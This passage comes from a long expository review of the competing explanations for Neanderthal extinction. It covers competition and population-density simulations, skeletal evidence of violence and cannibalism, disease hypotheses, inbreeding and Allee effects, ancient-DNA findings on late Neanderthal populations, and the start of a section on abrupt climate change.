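Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, reached a different conclusion with a more detailed model, which simulated both populations spreading, competing and interbreeding as temperature and vegetation changed. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared realistically only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate changes did not drive the overall extinction, though they mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe.

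The results differ partly because the models treat chance differently. Kolodny and Feldman follow separate bands, each of which can die out by bad luck. Timmermann treats a population as a density that grows and spreads smoothly, so luck plays almost no part and some other factor has to decide the outcome. Real bands did have bad luck, but they also had refuges that Kolodny and Feldman's main model lacks. Neither result can settle whether modern humans had an advantage.

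Most later models are agent-based, meaning they simulate many groups or individuals that each follow simple rules. One, *Exploring Late Pleistocene hominin dispersals, coexistence and extinction with agent-based multi-factor models*, produced several waves of modern humans out of Africa, most of which only partly replaced archaic populations. In the model, contact with modern humans did not automatically lead to the extinction of archaic populations.

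In *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025), Shao, Klein and colleagues studied Spain and Portugal. They used 99 sites with older tools, mostly Mousterian, to work out which climates suited Neanderthals, and 66 early Aurignacian sites to do the same for modern humans. They then scored how well every 20-kilometre square of land suited each population. Simulated groups grew in good squares, left crowded ones and could interbreed where the two populations met. The Neanderthals lived mainly in refuges near the coast and were already declining when modern humans arrived, probably because of an earlier cold phase. Where the two overlapped in the north, mixing of 2 to 6 per cent was possible.

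In this model, modern humans arrived too late to have started the decline. But the team assumed that the two populations affected each other only weakly, so we can learn little from the result about how much competition mattered once they met. The land scores also depend on where archaeologists have found sites, and Shao and colleagues warn that the scores are less certain in central Iberia, one of the places where Neanderthals could have persisted.

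In a November 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo tested the role of population numbers across Europe. They estimated how much food was available there between 55 and 27 ka, in steps of a thousand years, by combining climate simulations with animal remains from excavated sites, as described in RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*. They then simulated the history of Europe 15,520 times. Some runs had no modern humans, and others had modern human populations of different sizes and distributions.

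*Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (Sawczuk, 2026) reports that Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of simulations in which modern humans remained few, even through severe environmental change. When modern humans multiplied and spread, Neanderthal extinction became much more likely. This happened in the model even without better technology or violence. Changes in food supply helped explain where and when each population lived, but not the extinction across the continent.

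Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, adds that modern humans reached densities up to 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals', especially in central and eastern Europe. This is far less than Mellars and French's tenfold difference, but it could still be enough to explain the replacement. If the land could feed 25 per cent more modern humans than Neanderthals, and the competition coefficients b and c were equal and between 0.8 and 1.25, Neanderthals would disappear under the Lotka–Volterra equations whatever the starting numbers. Most extinctions in the simulations fell between 48 and 39 ka, close to the dates from real sites.

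The study also gives some support to the network explanation. Neanderthal bands that lived far apart were more vulnerable. Rueda reports that Neanderthals died out in 16 per cent of simulations when their mobility was high, and far more often when it was low. Modern humans could have harmed them simply by settling between their groups, because a band that had lost half its members would then have had trouble finding partners.

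Evidence from before modern humans settled in Europe is consistent with climate playing a limited role in the Neanderthals' disappearance. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, mapped the conditions at 123 Neanderthal fossil sites and looked for similar conditions elsewhere. The share of land they rated very suitable rose from 2.2 per cent at the start of that period to about 3.5 per cent between 64 and 51 ka. Neanderthals therefore still had suitable land when modern humans arrived, though the climate could have hurt them over the next ten thousand years.

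### What a successful simulation proves

*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that 12,982 of the runs fell into one group when the team sorted them by their outcomes and settings. Neanderthals died out in 98.2 per cent of that group, so at least 82 per cent of all the runs ended in extinction. That figure depends on how many runs the team made with large modern human populations and how many with small ones, so it is not the probability that the real Neanderthals would die out.

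Reproducing the extinction in a model shows that the model's assumptions are enough to cause it, but not that they are true, because other assumptions may work as well. Kolodny and Feldman's model produces the extinction with no advantage for modern humans, and Timmermann's does so with a large one. Neanderthals can also die out in models where culture feeds back on population, where interbreeding dilutes the Neanderthals, or where modern humans never appear.

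The problem exists even within a single model. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, Neanderthals cannot recover if b × M₂ is greater than M₁. Suppose M₁ is 1,000. A region that supports 1,200 modern humans with a b of 0.9 gives the same product, 1,080, as one that supports 1,080 with a b of 1. In the first case modern humans had a large advantage in numbers and somewhat different needs from Neanderthals, and in the second they had a small advantage and identical needs. Neanderthals disappear in both cases, so their disappearance alone is not evidence for one over the other. More detailed models have many more quantities like b and M₂, and Scherjon warns in *Virtual Neanderthals* (2019) that realistic models tend to contain elements that the data do not constrain.

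Simulations in which Neanderthals survive can be more informative than those in which they die out. When Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues kept modern humans scarce in their model, the Neanderthals usually survived the climate. But real Neanderthals could have died out in the same conditions if they suffered more from inbreeding or had fewer children than the simulated ones.

A better test is whether a model predicts evidence that nobody used to build it. If chance and migration decided the outcome, territories should have passed back and forth for a long time, and archaeologists should sometimes find Neanderthal layers above modern human ones. If modern humans had a steady advantage, such reversals should be rare. Grotte Mandrin would be one such reversal if the child's tooth found there belonged to a modern human, because Neanderthals lived in the cave again afterwards. The last phase of the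 replacement is less useful for this test because Kolodny and Feldman found that modern humans often advance steadily towards the end even in their simulations, where chance decides everything.

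## The case for violence or disease

In the competition models, Neanderthals can die out without anyone attacking them, but modern humans may also have harmed them directly, by killing or infecting them. Competition for food would leave fewer and smaller sites, and perhaps signs of hunger in bones and teeth. Killing would leave unhealed wounds, stone points lodged in bone, and unburied bodies. A fast epidemic would leave almost no trace on a skeleton, because it kills before bone can change.

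The cemetery of Jebel Sahaba, in the Nile valley, shows the traces that repeated violence can leave. It held at least 61 people, who died more than 13,000 years ago. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, examined the bones under a microscope and found over 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Some had healed and others had not, and several still had pieces of stone in them. No Neanderthal site has similar evidence, but none has as many graves in which it could be found.

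### Shanidar 3 and Saint-Césaire

Shanidar 3, an older man from Shanidar Cave in northern Iraq, is the best candidate for a Neanderthal killed by a modern human. About 50,000 years ago, something sharp cut into one of his left ribs. The bone had begun to heal, so he probably lived for a few weeks afterwards.

In 2009 Steven Churchill and colleagues tested which weapons could have caused the cut found in Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal. They drove copies of stone points into pig carcasses, some with the force of a heavy thrusting spear and some with the lower energy of a light thrown weapon. The hard blows tended to break ribs or damage several at once. The light ones did less damage, more like Shanidar 3's single cut, and the angle of his wound also suited a thrown weapon. Archaeologists associate light projectiles with modern humans and not with Neanderthals, so the team raised the possibility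 that a modern human had thrown the weapon that wounded him.

Churchill and colleagues could not rule out an accident, or a knife or thrusting spear, either of which a Neanderthal could have used. It is unclear whether any modern humans lived nearby. The best-known modern human skull of about that age in the region comes from Manot Cave in Israel, roughly 900 kilometres away. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* concludes that nobody can tell which population the attacker came from.

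A young adult Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire had a healed injury on the top of the head. Christoph Zollikofer, Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues found it when they reconstructed the broken skull on a computer. The scar has a nearly straight edge, so they inferred a blow from a blade, and its position suggested to them that the blow was deliberate. Scientific American's *Conflict and Care among the Neandertals* reports that they thought the attacker was most likely from the same group, because social animals interact mostly with their own group.

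That argument leaves out how often each kind of meeting turned violent. If 99 of every 100 meetings were within the group, the attacker was more likely to be an outsider only if meetings with outsiders were more than 99 times as likely to end in such a blow. Nobody knows the real figures. The injury could also have been an accident. *Earliest Cranio-Encephalic Trauma from the Levantine Middle Palaeolithic* notes that other researchers blamed a healed skull injury from Krapina on the ordinary hazards of living in caves. Whatever caused the Saint-Césaire injury, the person survived it.

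### Les Rois and Goyet

At Les Rois, a cave in southwestern France, excavators found a child's jaw with cut marks among Aurignacian remains. *Cutmarked human remains bearing Neandertal features and modern human remains* described some Neanderthal features in the jaw and offered three explanations. Modern humans might have eaten a Neanderthal child or used the jaw as a symbolic object. The people at Les Rois might have had a mixture of Neanderthal and modern features. Or the child might have been a modern human with some archaic features.

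The last explanation now looks best. According to Archaeology's *Paleolithic Child's Teeth Reexamined* (2026), Jérôme Isle de Beauchaine and colleagues found that the child's incisors lack the shovel shape typical of Neanderthals and that the enamel is as thick as in modern humans. They concluded that all the human bones from the cave belonged to modern humans. The dates also fit, at 28,000 to 30,000 radiocarbon years, or very roughly 32,000 to 35,000 calendar years, well after the Neanderthals disappeared. Modern humans also cut up their own dead, so cut marks do not require a Neanderthal victim. *The Oldest Anatomically Modern Humans from Far Southeast Europe* describes such marks on modern human bones from Buran-Kaya III in Crimea.

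The victims at Goyet, a cave in Belgium, were certainly Neanderthals. In *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe*, Rougier, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2016) identified 99 Neanderthal remains there, dated to between 45,500 and 40,500 years ago. Nearly a third of them have cut marks. Someone had stripped the flesh, smashed the long bones for marrow and used four bones to sharpen stone tools. Horse and reindeer bones from the cave were treated in much the same way, so the team concluded that people had probably eaten the Neanderthals.

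Rougier and colleagues thought other Neanderthals were responsible, because archaeologists did not yet know of any modern humans in the region at the time of the butchery. The discoveries at Ranis have weakened this argument. Goyet also contained LRJ tools, the kind that modern humans probably made at Ranis, so modern humans may have used the cave too. The main excavation, in 1868, mixed material from different periods, so nobody can tell which tools belong with the butchered bones.

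In 2025 Quentin Cosnefroy and colleagues counted at least six victims. Four were women or adolescent girls, who were short and lightly built, and two were children. Chemical traces in the bones suggested that the victims were not local. The team concluded that the killers had picked out weaker members of one or more outside groups, possibly during a conflict over territory. They thought the killers were more likely Neanderthals but did not rule out modern humans.

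The sex of the victims is weak evidence of selection. If four adults died at random, all four would be female about one time in 16. Women who had moved to join a partner's group would also look non-local. The use of human bone to sharpen tools suggests that the killers were Neanderthals, because the three other sites where Rougier and colleagues list Neanderthal bones used this way are also Neanderthal sites. Neanderthals certainly ate one another elsewhere. *Early Pleistocene cut marked hominin fossil from Koobi Fora, Kenya* lists several such sites, including Moula-Guercy in France, which dates from long before modern humans settled in Europe.

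### Injuries in both populations

In 2018 Judith Beier and colleagues found that Neanderthals and modern humans had similar rates of head injury, although researchers used to think that Neanderthals had unusually many. The team compared the skulls of 114 Neanderthals and 90 modern humans who lived between about 80 and 20 ka. They allowed for how much of each skull survived, because a nearly complete skull is more likely to show an injury than a small fragment. Men had more injuries than women in both populations. Among Neanderthals, injuries were more common in those who died young. Either Neanderthals suffered their injuries earlier in life, or those who survived an injury were more likely to die soon afterwards.

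The skull sample could miss evidence of regular attacks by modern humans, even though attacks they usually won might have left Neanderthals with more injuries. Many of the Neanderthals in the sample lived before the two groups overlapped in Europe, so an increase in violence at the end could easily disappear in the average. The sample would also miss spear wounds to the stomach, which leave no mark on the skull.

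Both populations were violent even without contact with each other. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* describes a skull from Sima de los Huesos in Spain with two similar fractures above the face, apparently from two blows with the same object. That person lived some 430,000 years ago and was related to the early Neanderthals. *State of the art forensic techniques reveal evidence of interpersonal violence* examines the skull of a modern human man who died in Romania about 33,000 years ago, after the Neanderthals had disappeared.

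The southwest Asian evidence is harder to attribute to a particular attacker. Live Science's *100,000 years ago, one of the earliest Homo sapiens outside Africa* describes Qafzeh 25, an early modern human from Israel who was probably stabbed in the face with a stone tool. The wound had begun to heal. Archaeology's *Jaw Wound in 90,000-Year-Old Fossil Points to Violence Among Modern Humans* (2026) says an accident is possible but less likely. As with Shanidar 3, the bone cannot show who held the weapon.

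### The argument from warfare

Bones provide little evidence of widespread conflict, so the case for it depends mostly on comparison with other hunters and other apes. The biologist Nicholas Longrich argues in The Conversation's *War in the time of Neanderthals* that top predators have few enemies to keep their numbers down, so they come into conflict over hunting grounds. Male chimpanzees gang up to kill males from neighbouring groups. If humans and chimpanzees inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor, Neanderthals would have inherited it too.

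Chimpanzees can benefit from killing their neighbours. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) describes a community at Ngogo in Uganda that killed many of its neighbours and took over some of their land. Its females then had more young, and more of the infants survived. Violence could explain how Homo sapiens replaced archaic humans only if killing likewise helped one population grow at the other's expense.

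The inheritance argument is weaker. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* accepts that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill outsiders at similar rates, but notes that each could have developed the behaviour separately. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and researchers have not seen them raid and kill their neighbours. *The controversial origins of war and peace* concludes that hunter-gatherers often fought wars but also cooperated with other groups, depending on the circumstances. Relations between modern humans and Neanderthals probably varied too, since they had children together, although this doesn't prove that their encounters were friendly.

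Hostility alone would not have favoured modern humans, since in the competition equations it tends to protect the population already there. Modern humans would have needed another advantage, such as better weapons or larger groups. Chimpanzees usually attack when they heavily outnumber their victim. If people did the same, violence would have made an advantage in numbers more decisive, and it would be hard to separate the effect of violence from the effect of numbers.

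### The missing massacre

Archaeologists have found no site where modern humans clearly massacred Neanderthals. The palaeoanthropologist John Shea notes in Discover's *Did Ancient Humans Ever Go to War With Neanderthals?* that even fossil evidence of face-to-face contact is slim. How much this counts against the violence explanation depends on how many killings archaeologists should expect to find.

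If modern humans had killed one in twenty Neanderthals before they could have children, modern humans would have had a growth advantage of about 5 per cent per generation, enough to replace Neanderthals within the likely overlap in Europe. If half of those killings had marked a bone and a third of those marks had survived, only about one Neanderthal in 120 would have a visible wound from a modern human. Among the remains of 30 Neanderthals from the overlap, there would be a 78 per cent chance of finding no such wound.

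If modern humans had killed half of all Neanderthals, the chance of finding no such wound would fall to about 7 per cent. The absence of such wounds is therefore evidence against killing on that scale, but it hardly helps us tell whether modern humans killed Neanderthals occasionally or never. The figures for marks and survival are guesses, and even from a real wound we could not tell who the attacker was.

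A massacre might be easier to recognise. At El Sidrón in Spain, archaeologists have found the butchered remains of about 13 Neanderthals from around 49,000 years ago, so evidence of a whole group's death can survive. But if a few hunters raided a camp and left the bodies in the open, archaeologists would probably find nothing.

### Disease in the Levant

Longrich also treats the long delay before modern humans spread through Eurasia as evidence that Neanderthals resisted them by force. Modern humans had reached the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean, well over 100,000 years ago. The boundary between the two populations seems to have stayed there for tens of thousands of years. It then moved across Eurasia in a much shorter time.

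Gili Greenbaum and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019, in a separate paper from the one on networks. They suggested that each population had some resistance to the diseases it had long lived with, but little to the other's. Groups near the boundary caught new diseases when they met. Any group that moved into the other population's territory met more carriers and lost more people, so neither side could advance far.

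The same meetings slowly removed the barrier, because interbreeding passed on immune genes that gave some protection against the other population's diseases. As the illness became less severe, the two populations could meet and interbreed more, which spread the protective genes faster. Greenbaum and colleagues used equations for disease and gene flow to show that, under these conditions, a boundary could stay still for a long time and then break down.

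The population with fewer new diseases to overcome could have moved into the other's territory first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that modern humans carried ten diseases new to Neanderthals, while Neanderthals carried five new to modern humans. If each population became resistant to one disease every 2,000 years, then after 10,000 years modern humans would be resistant to all five, but Neanderthals would still be vulnerable to five of the ten. Modern humans could then have entered Neanderthal land with little risk from disease while still infecting the people there. Neanderthals far from the Levant would have been even more vulnerable, because they had not yet encountered the diseases or received the protective genes.

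The team thought that modern humans carried more diseases because they came from the tropics, which have more kinds of parasites and infections. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference for that period. There may not have been a steady boundary either. The Levant has few human fossils from this time, and the two populations could have lived there at alternating times as the climate changed.

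Outside the Levant, low population density is a problem for any explanation based on epidemics. Smallpox and measles, the diseases in the familiar comparison with the Americas after 1492, need large populations to keep spreading. Measles dies out on islands with fewer than a few hundred thousand people. In a band of 25 hunters, such a disease would infect nearly everyone within weeks and then disappear unless a sick person carried it to another band.

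A single epidemic would not have been enough either. In the standard model, a disease that each patient passes to two others infects about 80 per cent of the people who mix freely. If it killed a tenth of them, the population would fall by 8 per cent, and at a growth rate of 0.5 per cent a year the population would recover in about 17 years. Disease could have caused the extinction only if outbreaks kept returning, or if Neanderthals were already too few to recover.

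Long-lasting infections are therefore better candidates. Charlotte Houldcroft and Simon Underdown suggested in 2016 that modern humans could have passed on herpesviruses, tuberculosis, tapeworms and the bacteria that cause stomach ulcers. Underdown had earlier proposed a brain disease like kuru, which spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea when they ate their dead relatives. The butchered remains at Goyet show that some late Neanderthals could have caught a disease this way. But Rougier and colleagues found no similar butchery at the four other sites within about 250 kilometres with Neanderthal remains from that period, and at one of them, Spy, Neanderthals probably buried their dead.

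### The search for pathogens

Infections seldom leave marks on bone. *Possible Causes of Hypertrophic Osteoarthropathy in the La Ferrassie 1 Neanderthal* mentions one Neanderthal whose damaged spine is consistent with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people can catch from animals. He could have caught it by butchering prey or eating raw meat, so his infection would not be evidence of contact with modern humans.

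Ancient DNA should be more useful, but the evidence so far is poor. *Reconstructing Prehistoric Viral Genomes from Neanderthal Sequencing Data* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) reports traces of an adenovirus, a herpesvirus and a papillomavirus among 1.2 billion DNA fragments from a Neanderthal bone from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia. The matching fragments had the chemical damage typical of old DNA, and there were more matches than with random sequences of the same length and composition.

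But the matching fragments averaged only 17 to 20 letters of DNA. A random run of 13 letters, the length of the shortest matches, has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of appearing somewhere in a herpesvirus genome, so among more than a billion fragments that would happen millions of times. The comparison with random sequences helps, but real genomes also contain repeated patterns that random sequences lack. Even if the viruses are real, both populations could have inherited them from their common ancestor, or Neanderthals could have given them to modern humans, as Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge.

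*The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025), the largest survey of ancient diseases in the region, searched DNA from 1,313 people. The oldest lived about 37,000 years ago, after most or all Neanderthals had disappeared, so the survey can't show directly whether disease helped kill them. The earliest diseases it detected that spread from animals date from about 6,500 years ago, when many people kept livestock. This gives some reason to doubt that early modern humans carried the kinds of epidemic that later farmers did.

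The best place to look for evidence of disease is in the teeth of the last European Neanderthals, because blood can leave traces of a pathogen's DNA inside a tooth. Finding the same strain in those teeth and in the first modern humans nearby, but not in earlier Neanderthals, would be the first direct evidence that modern humans had infected Neanderthals. The search would probably miss RNA viruses, such as influenza, because RNA breaks down much faster than DNA.

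## The case that Neanderthals were too few to last

The explanations so far all give modern humans some part in the Neanderthals' extinction, but small, scattered populations can also die out on their own. Relatives have children together, people cannot find partners, and a few bad years in a row can wipe out a group. On this view, Neanderthals could have disappeared without any competitor, and modern humans moved into land that was already emptying.

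Few researchers dispute that Neanderthals were rare, with an effective population size of only a few thousand. It is less clear whether their small numbers were enough to cause their extinction.

### Inbreeding, missing partners and bad luck

Everyone carries some harmful gene variants that have little effect as long as the other copy of the gene works. Related parents are more likely to carry the same variant, so their children are more likely to inherit two bad copies. Geneticists express this burden as the number of lethal equivalents, I, which is roughly how many variants in a person's genome would kill a child who inherited two copies. The share of children who die because their parents are related is about

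1 − e^(−F × I / 2)

F is the chance that a child's two copies of a gene come from the same recent ancestor. It is 1/16 if the parents are first cousins and 1/8 if they are half-siblings. Estimates of I for living people range from 0.58 to 3.2, so half-siblings would lose an extra 4 to 18 per cent of their children.

The second danger is the Allee effect, a fall in population growth when numbers or density are low. A young adult in a band of 25 may have no unrelated partner within several days' walk. Small groups also have fewer people to hunt large animals and help look after children.

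The third is chance. If eight children grow up in a band, there is a 7 per cent chance that at least seven are the same sex, which would leave few couples in the next generation. Among 800 children, a split that uneven is practically impossible.

### How small was too small

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues simulated all three dangers with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They took birth and death rates from recent hunter-gatherers, so the simulated Neanderthals had no disadvantage except small numbers. The populations started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people. Chance affected births, deaths and the sex of children in every run. Some runs added one of the other two dangers, and others added both. The team ran each setting ten times, for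 10,000 simulated years each time.

Inbreeding caused few extinctions in the simulations. With its effects set at levels estimated for living people, only populations of 50 were at risk, and larger ones survived. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of 50, every band would have had to die out, and a population of that size did so in only about one run in ten.

The Allee effect was far more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who have a child in a given year is

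E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

Here N is the population size and p₀ is the share when partners are easy to find, which the team set at 33 per cent, or one child per woman every three years. A is the population size at which the share falls to half of p₀. With an A of 301, a population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs. Its women would at first have had a child about every four years, which is normal for recent hunter-gatherers, whose averages range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. But the gap between births grows as the population shrinks, and at 300 people it would be about six years. Populations of every starting size could die out even when the initial gap was within the normal range.

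Vaesen and colleagues combined the two effects for the three smallest starting sizes. Strong inbreeding made extinction easier for the smallest populations but made no difference at 500. Their result therefore depends almost entirely on A, the population size at which half the women who would otherwise have had a child go without. Nobody has measured A for humans. By their equation, an A of about 300 is enough to drive a population of 1,000 extinct, but for a population of 70,000, A would have to be roughly 19,000. An A that high is believable only if the groups were so far apart that most seldom met, in which case the distance between groups mattered more than the total population.

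Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) simulated a much larger population in *Living on the edge*, starting with 35,000 women in three regions of Europe. They first chose birth and death rates that kept the population roughly stable, then lowered the fertility of the youngest mothers, aged about 18 to 20. When that fertility fell by 2.7 per cent, the population died out in about half of the simulations, after about 11,000 years on average. When it fell by 8 per cent, the population died out in 93 per cent of them, after about 4,800 years. The team suggests that food shortages could have lowered fertility, because women need a certain amount of body fat to conceive.

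"Extinction" here means fewer than 5,000 individuals, which was the largest starting population in the other study. The small percentages are less surprising than they sound, because any population that exactly replaces itself will shrink if births fall even slightly and stay low. At a loss of 0.7 per cent per generation, 70,000 people become fewer than 5,000 within 400 generations, or 10,000 years. In a real population, each survivor would have more game, and births would probably recover. The model has no such feedback, so it cannot show that a small fall in fertility would have lasted long enough to matter. The model also predicts that a 5 per cent fall in infant survival would end the population in 20 years, which cannot be right because many of the original adults would still be alive.

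### Why they lasted so long

Neanderthals had been rare for hundreds of thousands of years and had lived through several ice ages, yet they died out only after modern humans arrived. Small numbers alone don't easily explain that timing.

Rough arithmetic shows how serious this objection is. If Neanderthals had a constant 10 per cent chance of dying out in every 10,000 years, they would have had only a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years. If the risk was 2 per cent, the chance of lasting that long rises to 55 per cent, but the chance of dying out during a particular 5,000 to 7,000 years, such as the overlap with modern humans in Europe, is only a little over 1 per cent. So if the risk was low enough to explain their long survival, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they died out during that overlap.

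Vaesen and colleagues reply that good and bad luck usually cancel out across many groups, but that eventually everything goes wrong at once. This explains how a small population could last a long time and then disappear, but not why it disappeared when it did. They explain the timing partly by modern humans settling between Neanderthal groups, which they say sped up an extinction that was likely anyway.

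An earlier replacement in Siberia suggests another explanation for the timing. Massilani and colleagues found no sign that the eastern Neanderthals of the Altai mixed with the western Neanderthals who replaced them, possibly because the eastern group had already died out. If regional populations often died out like this, Neanderthals as a whole could survive as long as Neanderthals from elsewhere resettled the empty land. Once modern humans were in Europe, they could resettle it first. In that case, Neanderthals need not have become more fragile, but their extinction could not be explained without modern humans.

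### The inbred Neanderthals

The best-known evidence for inbreeding comes from a Neanderthal woman who lived in the Altai about 120,000 years ago. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* says her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. A child of half-siblings from an otherwise large population would inherit matching copies of about 12.5 per cent of the genome. Her copies match across about 20 per cent, so her parents must also have shared many ancestors further back, as people do in a population that has been small for a long time.

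Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals*, studied a community using DNA from 11 Neanderthals at Chagyrskaya Cave, also in the Altai. A man and a teenage girl shared half their DNA but had different mitochondrial DNA, so they could not be mother and son or full siblings, and he must have been her father. All eight people with good enough DNA had long stretches where their two copies of the genome matched, about as many as mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20.

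The men's Y chromosomes traced back to a common ancestor only about 450 years earlier, while the mitochondrial lines went back about 4,300 years. The team's best explanation was a community of about 20 people in which most of the women had come from other groups. The number 20 is uncertain, because a community of 300 in which a few men fathered most of the children fitted the data only slightly worse.

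Inbreeding may have affected Neanderthals in Spain too. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* treats unusual bone development in the group from El Sidrón cave as a sign of inbreeding. Such anomalies can run in families without doing much harm, so they are better evidence that the parents were related than that the group's health was failing.

The most striking claim of isolation concerns "Thorin", a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin in the Rhône valley who lived between 50,000 and 42,000 years ago, according to Science News' *Ancient DNA unveils a previously unknown line of Neandertals*. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals* (Slimak and colleagues, 2024) found that his lineage had separated from those of other late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago and showed no later mixing with them. It concluded that his people had stayed genetically isolated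 for some 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived in neighbouring regions. His genome also has many stretches where the two copies of his DNA match, which Archaeology's *Possible Isolated Lineage of Neanderthals Identified* reports as a sign that his ancestors were closely related.

The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks argues in *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals* that headlines about 50,000 years of isolation were based on a misunderstanding of what genetic variation can show. A newer find, a Neanderthal tooth from Couvin in Belgium, also makes the isolation look less extreme. It belongs to the same deep maternal lineage as Thorin, so that lineage was not confined to one valley. Without the radiocarbon dates, estimates from mitochondrial DNA put both individuals at more than 100,000 years old. If Thorin was that old, he lived soon after his lineage split off,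 and most of the 50,000 years of isolation would disappear. The position of both finds in the ground supports the younger dates, but nobody has explained the mismatch.

### One maternal lineage and a late decline

Two studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about the condition of Europe's last Neanderthals. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou and colleagues found that a single maternal lineage had spread quickly and replaced almost all the maternal diversity from before 65 ka. The exceptions were two Neanderthals from France, Thorin and one from Les Cottés. Kuta (2026) reports in *What Killed the Neanderthals?* that the population shrank when the climate cooled and later recovered. Fotiadou's team found a second rapid decline after about 45 ka, with the lowest point at about 42 ka.

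Mitochondrial DNA can reveal such a decline because, when there are fewer mothers, two people's maternal lines tend to meet fewer generations back. In a population with 1,000 mothers, two people have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the same mother. But neighbours also tend to share recent maternal ancestors, so several samples from one area can make a population look smaller than it was.

However, three Neanderthal Y chromosomes from Belgium belong to branches that separated about 118,000 years ago, so older male lines survived even if older female lines did not. The spread of one maternal lineage therefore does not necessarily mean that a single small group founded the whole late population.

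### The Neanderthals of the Meuse basin

Those Y chromosomes come from the second study, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). It covers 27 Neanderthals from ten sites, mostly in the Meuse basin in Belgium, who lived within the last 52,500 years. One of them, a woman from Goyet who lived about 45,000 years ago, had enough surviving DNA for a high-quality genome.

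Matching stretches in a genome break up over the generations, so their length shows how recently the parents shared an ancestor. The Goyet woman didn't have the excess of long stretches found in the Altai Neanderthals, so her parents were probably not close relatives. Her number of shorter stretches suggests that her ancestors over the previous few dozen generations had also lived in a larger or better-connected population than the Altai Neanderthals.

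*The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) confuses two results in reporting that the team found almost no mating between relatives, even those as distant as first cousins. The test that could detect cousins compared the dead individuals with one another and showed that those with enough DNA were not closely related. It did not test whether their parents were related to each other. The evidence about mating comes from the Goyet woman's genome alone, although the similarity of Neanderthals from different Belgian sites also suggests that the groups there exchanged partners.

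Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also checked whether harmful mutations had built up over time, as they did in woolly mammoths before their extinction. Three measures showed no significant increase between early and late Neanderthals, though two of the tests gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.10, not far from the usual cut-off of 0.05. Only five high-quality Neanderthal genomes exist, so the tests could have missed a modest change, but a steady genetic collapse should have been easier to detect.

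These Neanderthals were still not numerous. The two copies of the Goyet woman's genome differ at about 1.5 in every 10,000 positions, slightly fewer than in the inbred Altai woman. The formula and mutation rate used earlier for the Altai woman give an effective population size of about 3,000. The Goyet woman's people seem to have avoided inbreeding by staying in contact with other groups.

### Whether the two studies conflict

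Both sets of results can be correct. Fotiadou and colleagues estimated how many mothers there were, while the Goyet genome shows how closely one woman's parents were related. She also lived at about the time the decline began, so her genome cannot reflect what happened over the next 3,000 years. Even a genome from the end of that period might show little sign of the decline, because a population can collapse faster than it becomes inbred. If the effective size fell to 500, the population would lose only about 2 per cent of its genetic diversity in 20 generations, or 500 years.

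The Meuse genomes are strong evidence against the idea that Neanderthals died out because their genes had slowly deteriorated. They are weaker evidence against the simulations by Vaesen and colleagues, in which inbreeding was not the main problem. In *Ancient DNA Reveals a Genetic Surprise in The Last Neanderthals* (Cockerill, 2026), Bossoms Mesa says the results do not rule out "demographic vulnerability".

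But the Allee effect also depends on isolation, and people who regularly found partners in other groups were not yet suffering much from it. In northwestern Europe, at least, it must have become serious late, after about 45 ka, when modern humans had already reached Ranis. Small numbers can explain why Neanderthals could not recover from a new problem, such as competition or a harsher climate, but they don't explain well why the decline began.

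A high-quality genome from a Neanderthal who died less than about 43,000 years ago would show whether the groups had become isolated from one another by then. The woman from the Grotte du Renne, who lived about 42,000 years ago, is a good candidate, but her remains have so far yielded too little DNA.

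## The case for climate and a volcanic eruption

Climate may have been the new problem from which the few remaining Neanderthals could not recover. Between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago, Europe repeatedly swung between mild and very cold conditions, sometimes within a single lifetime. On this view, the cold phases killed the Neanderthals or drove them out of one region after another, and modern humans later settled land that was already empty.

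### Ice, mud and stalagmites

The most detailed record of these swings comes from Greenland, where snow has built up in yearly layers. Snow that falls in colder conditions contains less of a heavy form of oxygen, so a long core of ice gives an approximate history of temperature. *The anatomy of past abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice* (Capron, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2021) describes sudden warmings of 5 to 16 °C. In both ice cores studied, most warmings took less than a century. Temperatures then fell slowly before dropping abruptly to full glacial cold. A cycle usually lasted 500 to 2,000 years, according to *Pollen from the Deep-Sea*. Changes in the Atlantic currents that carry heat north were probably involved, but researchers disagree about what set them off.

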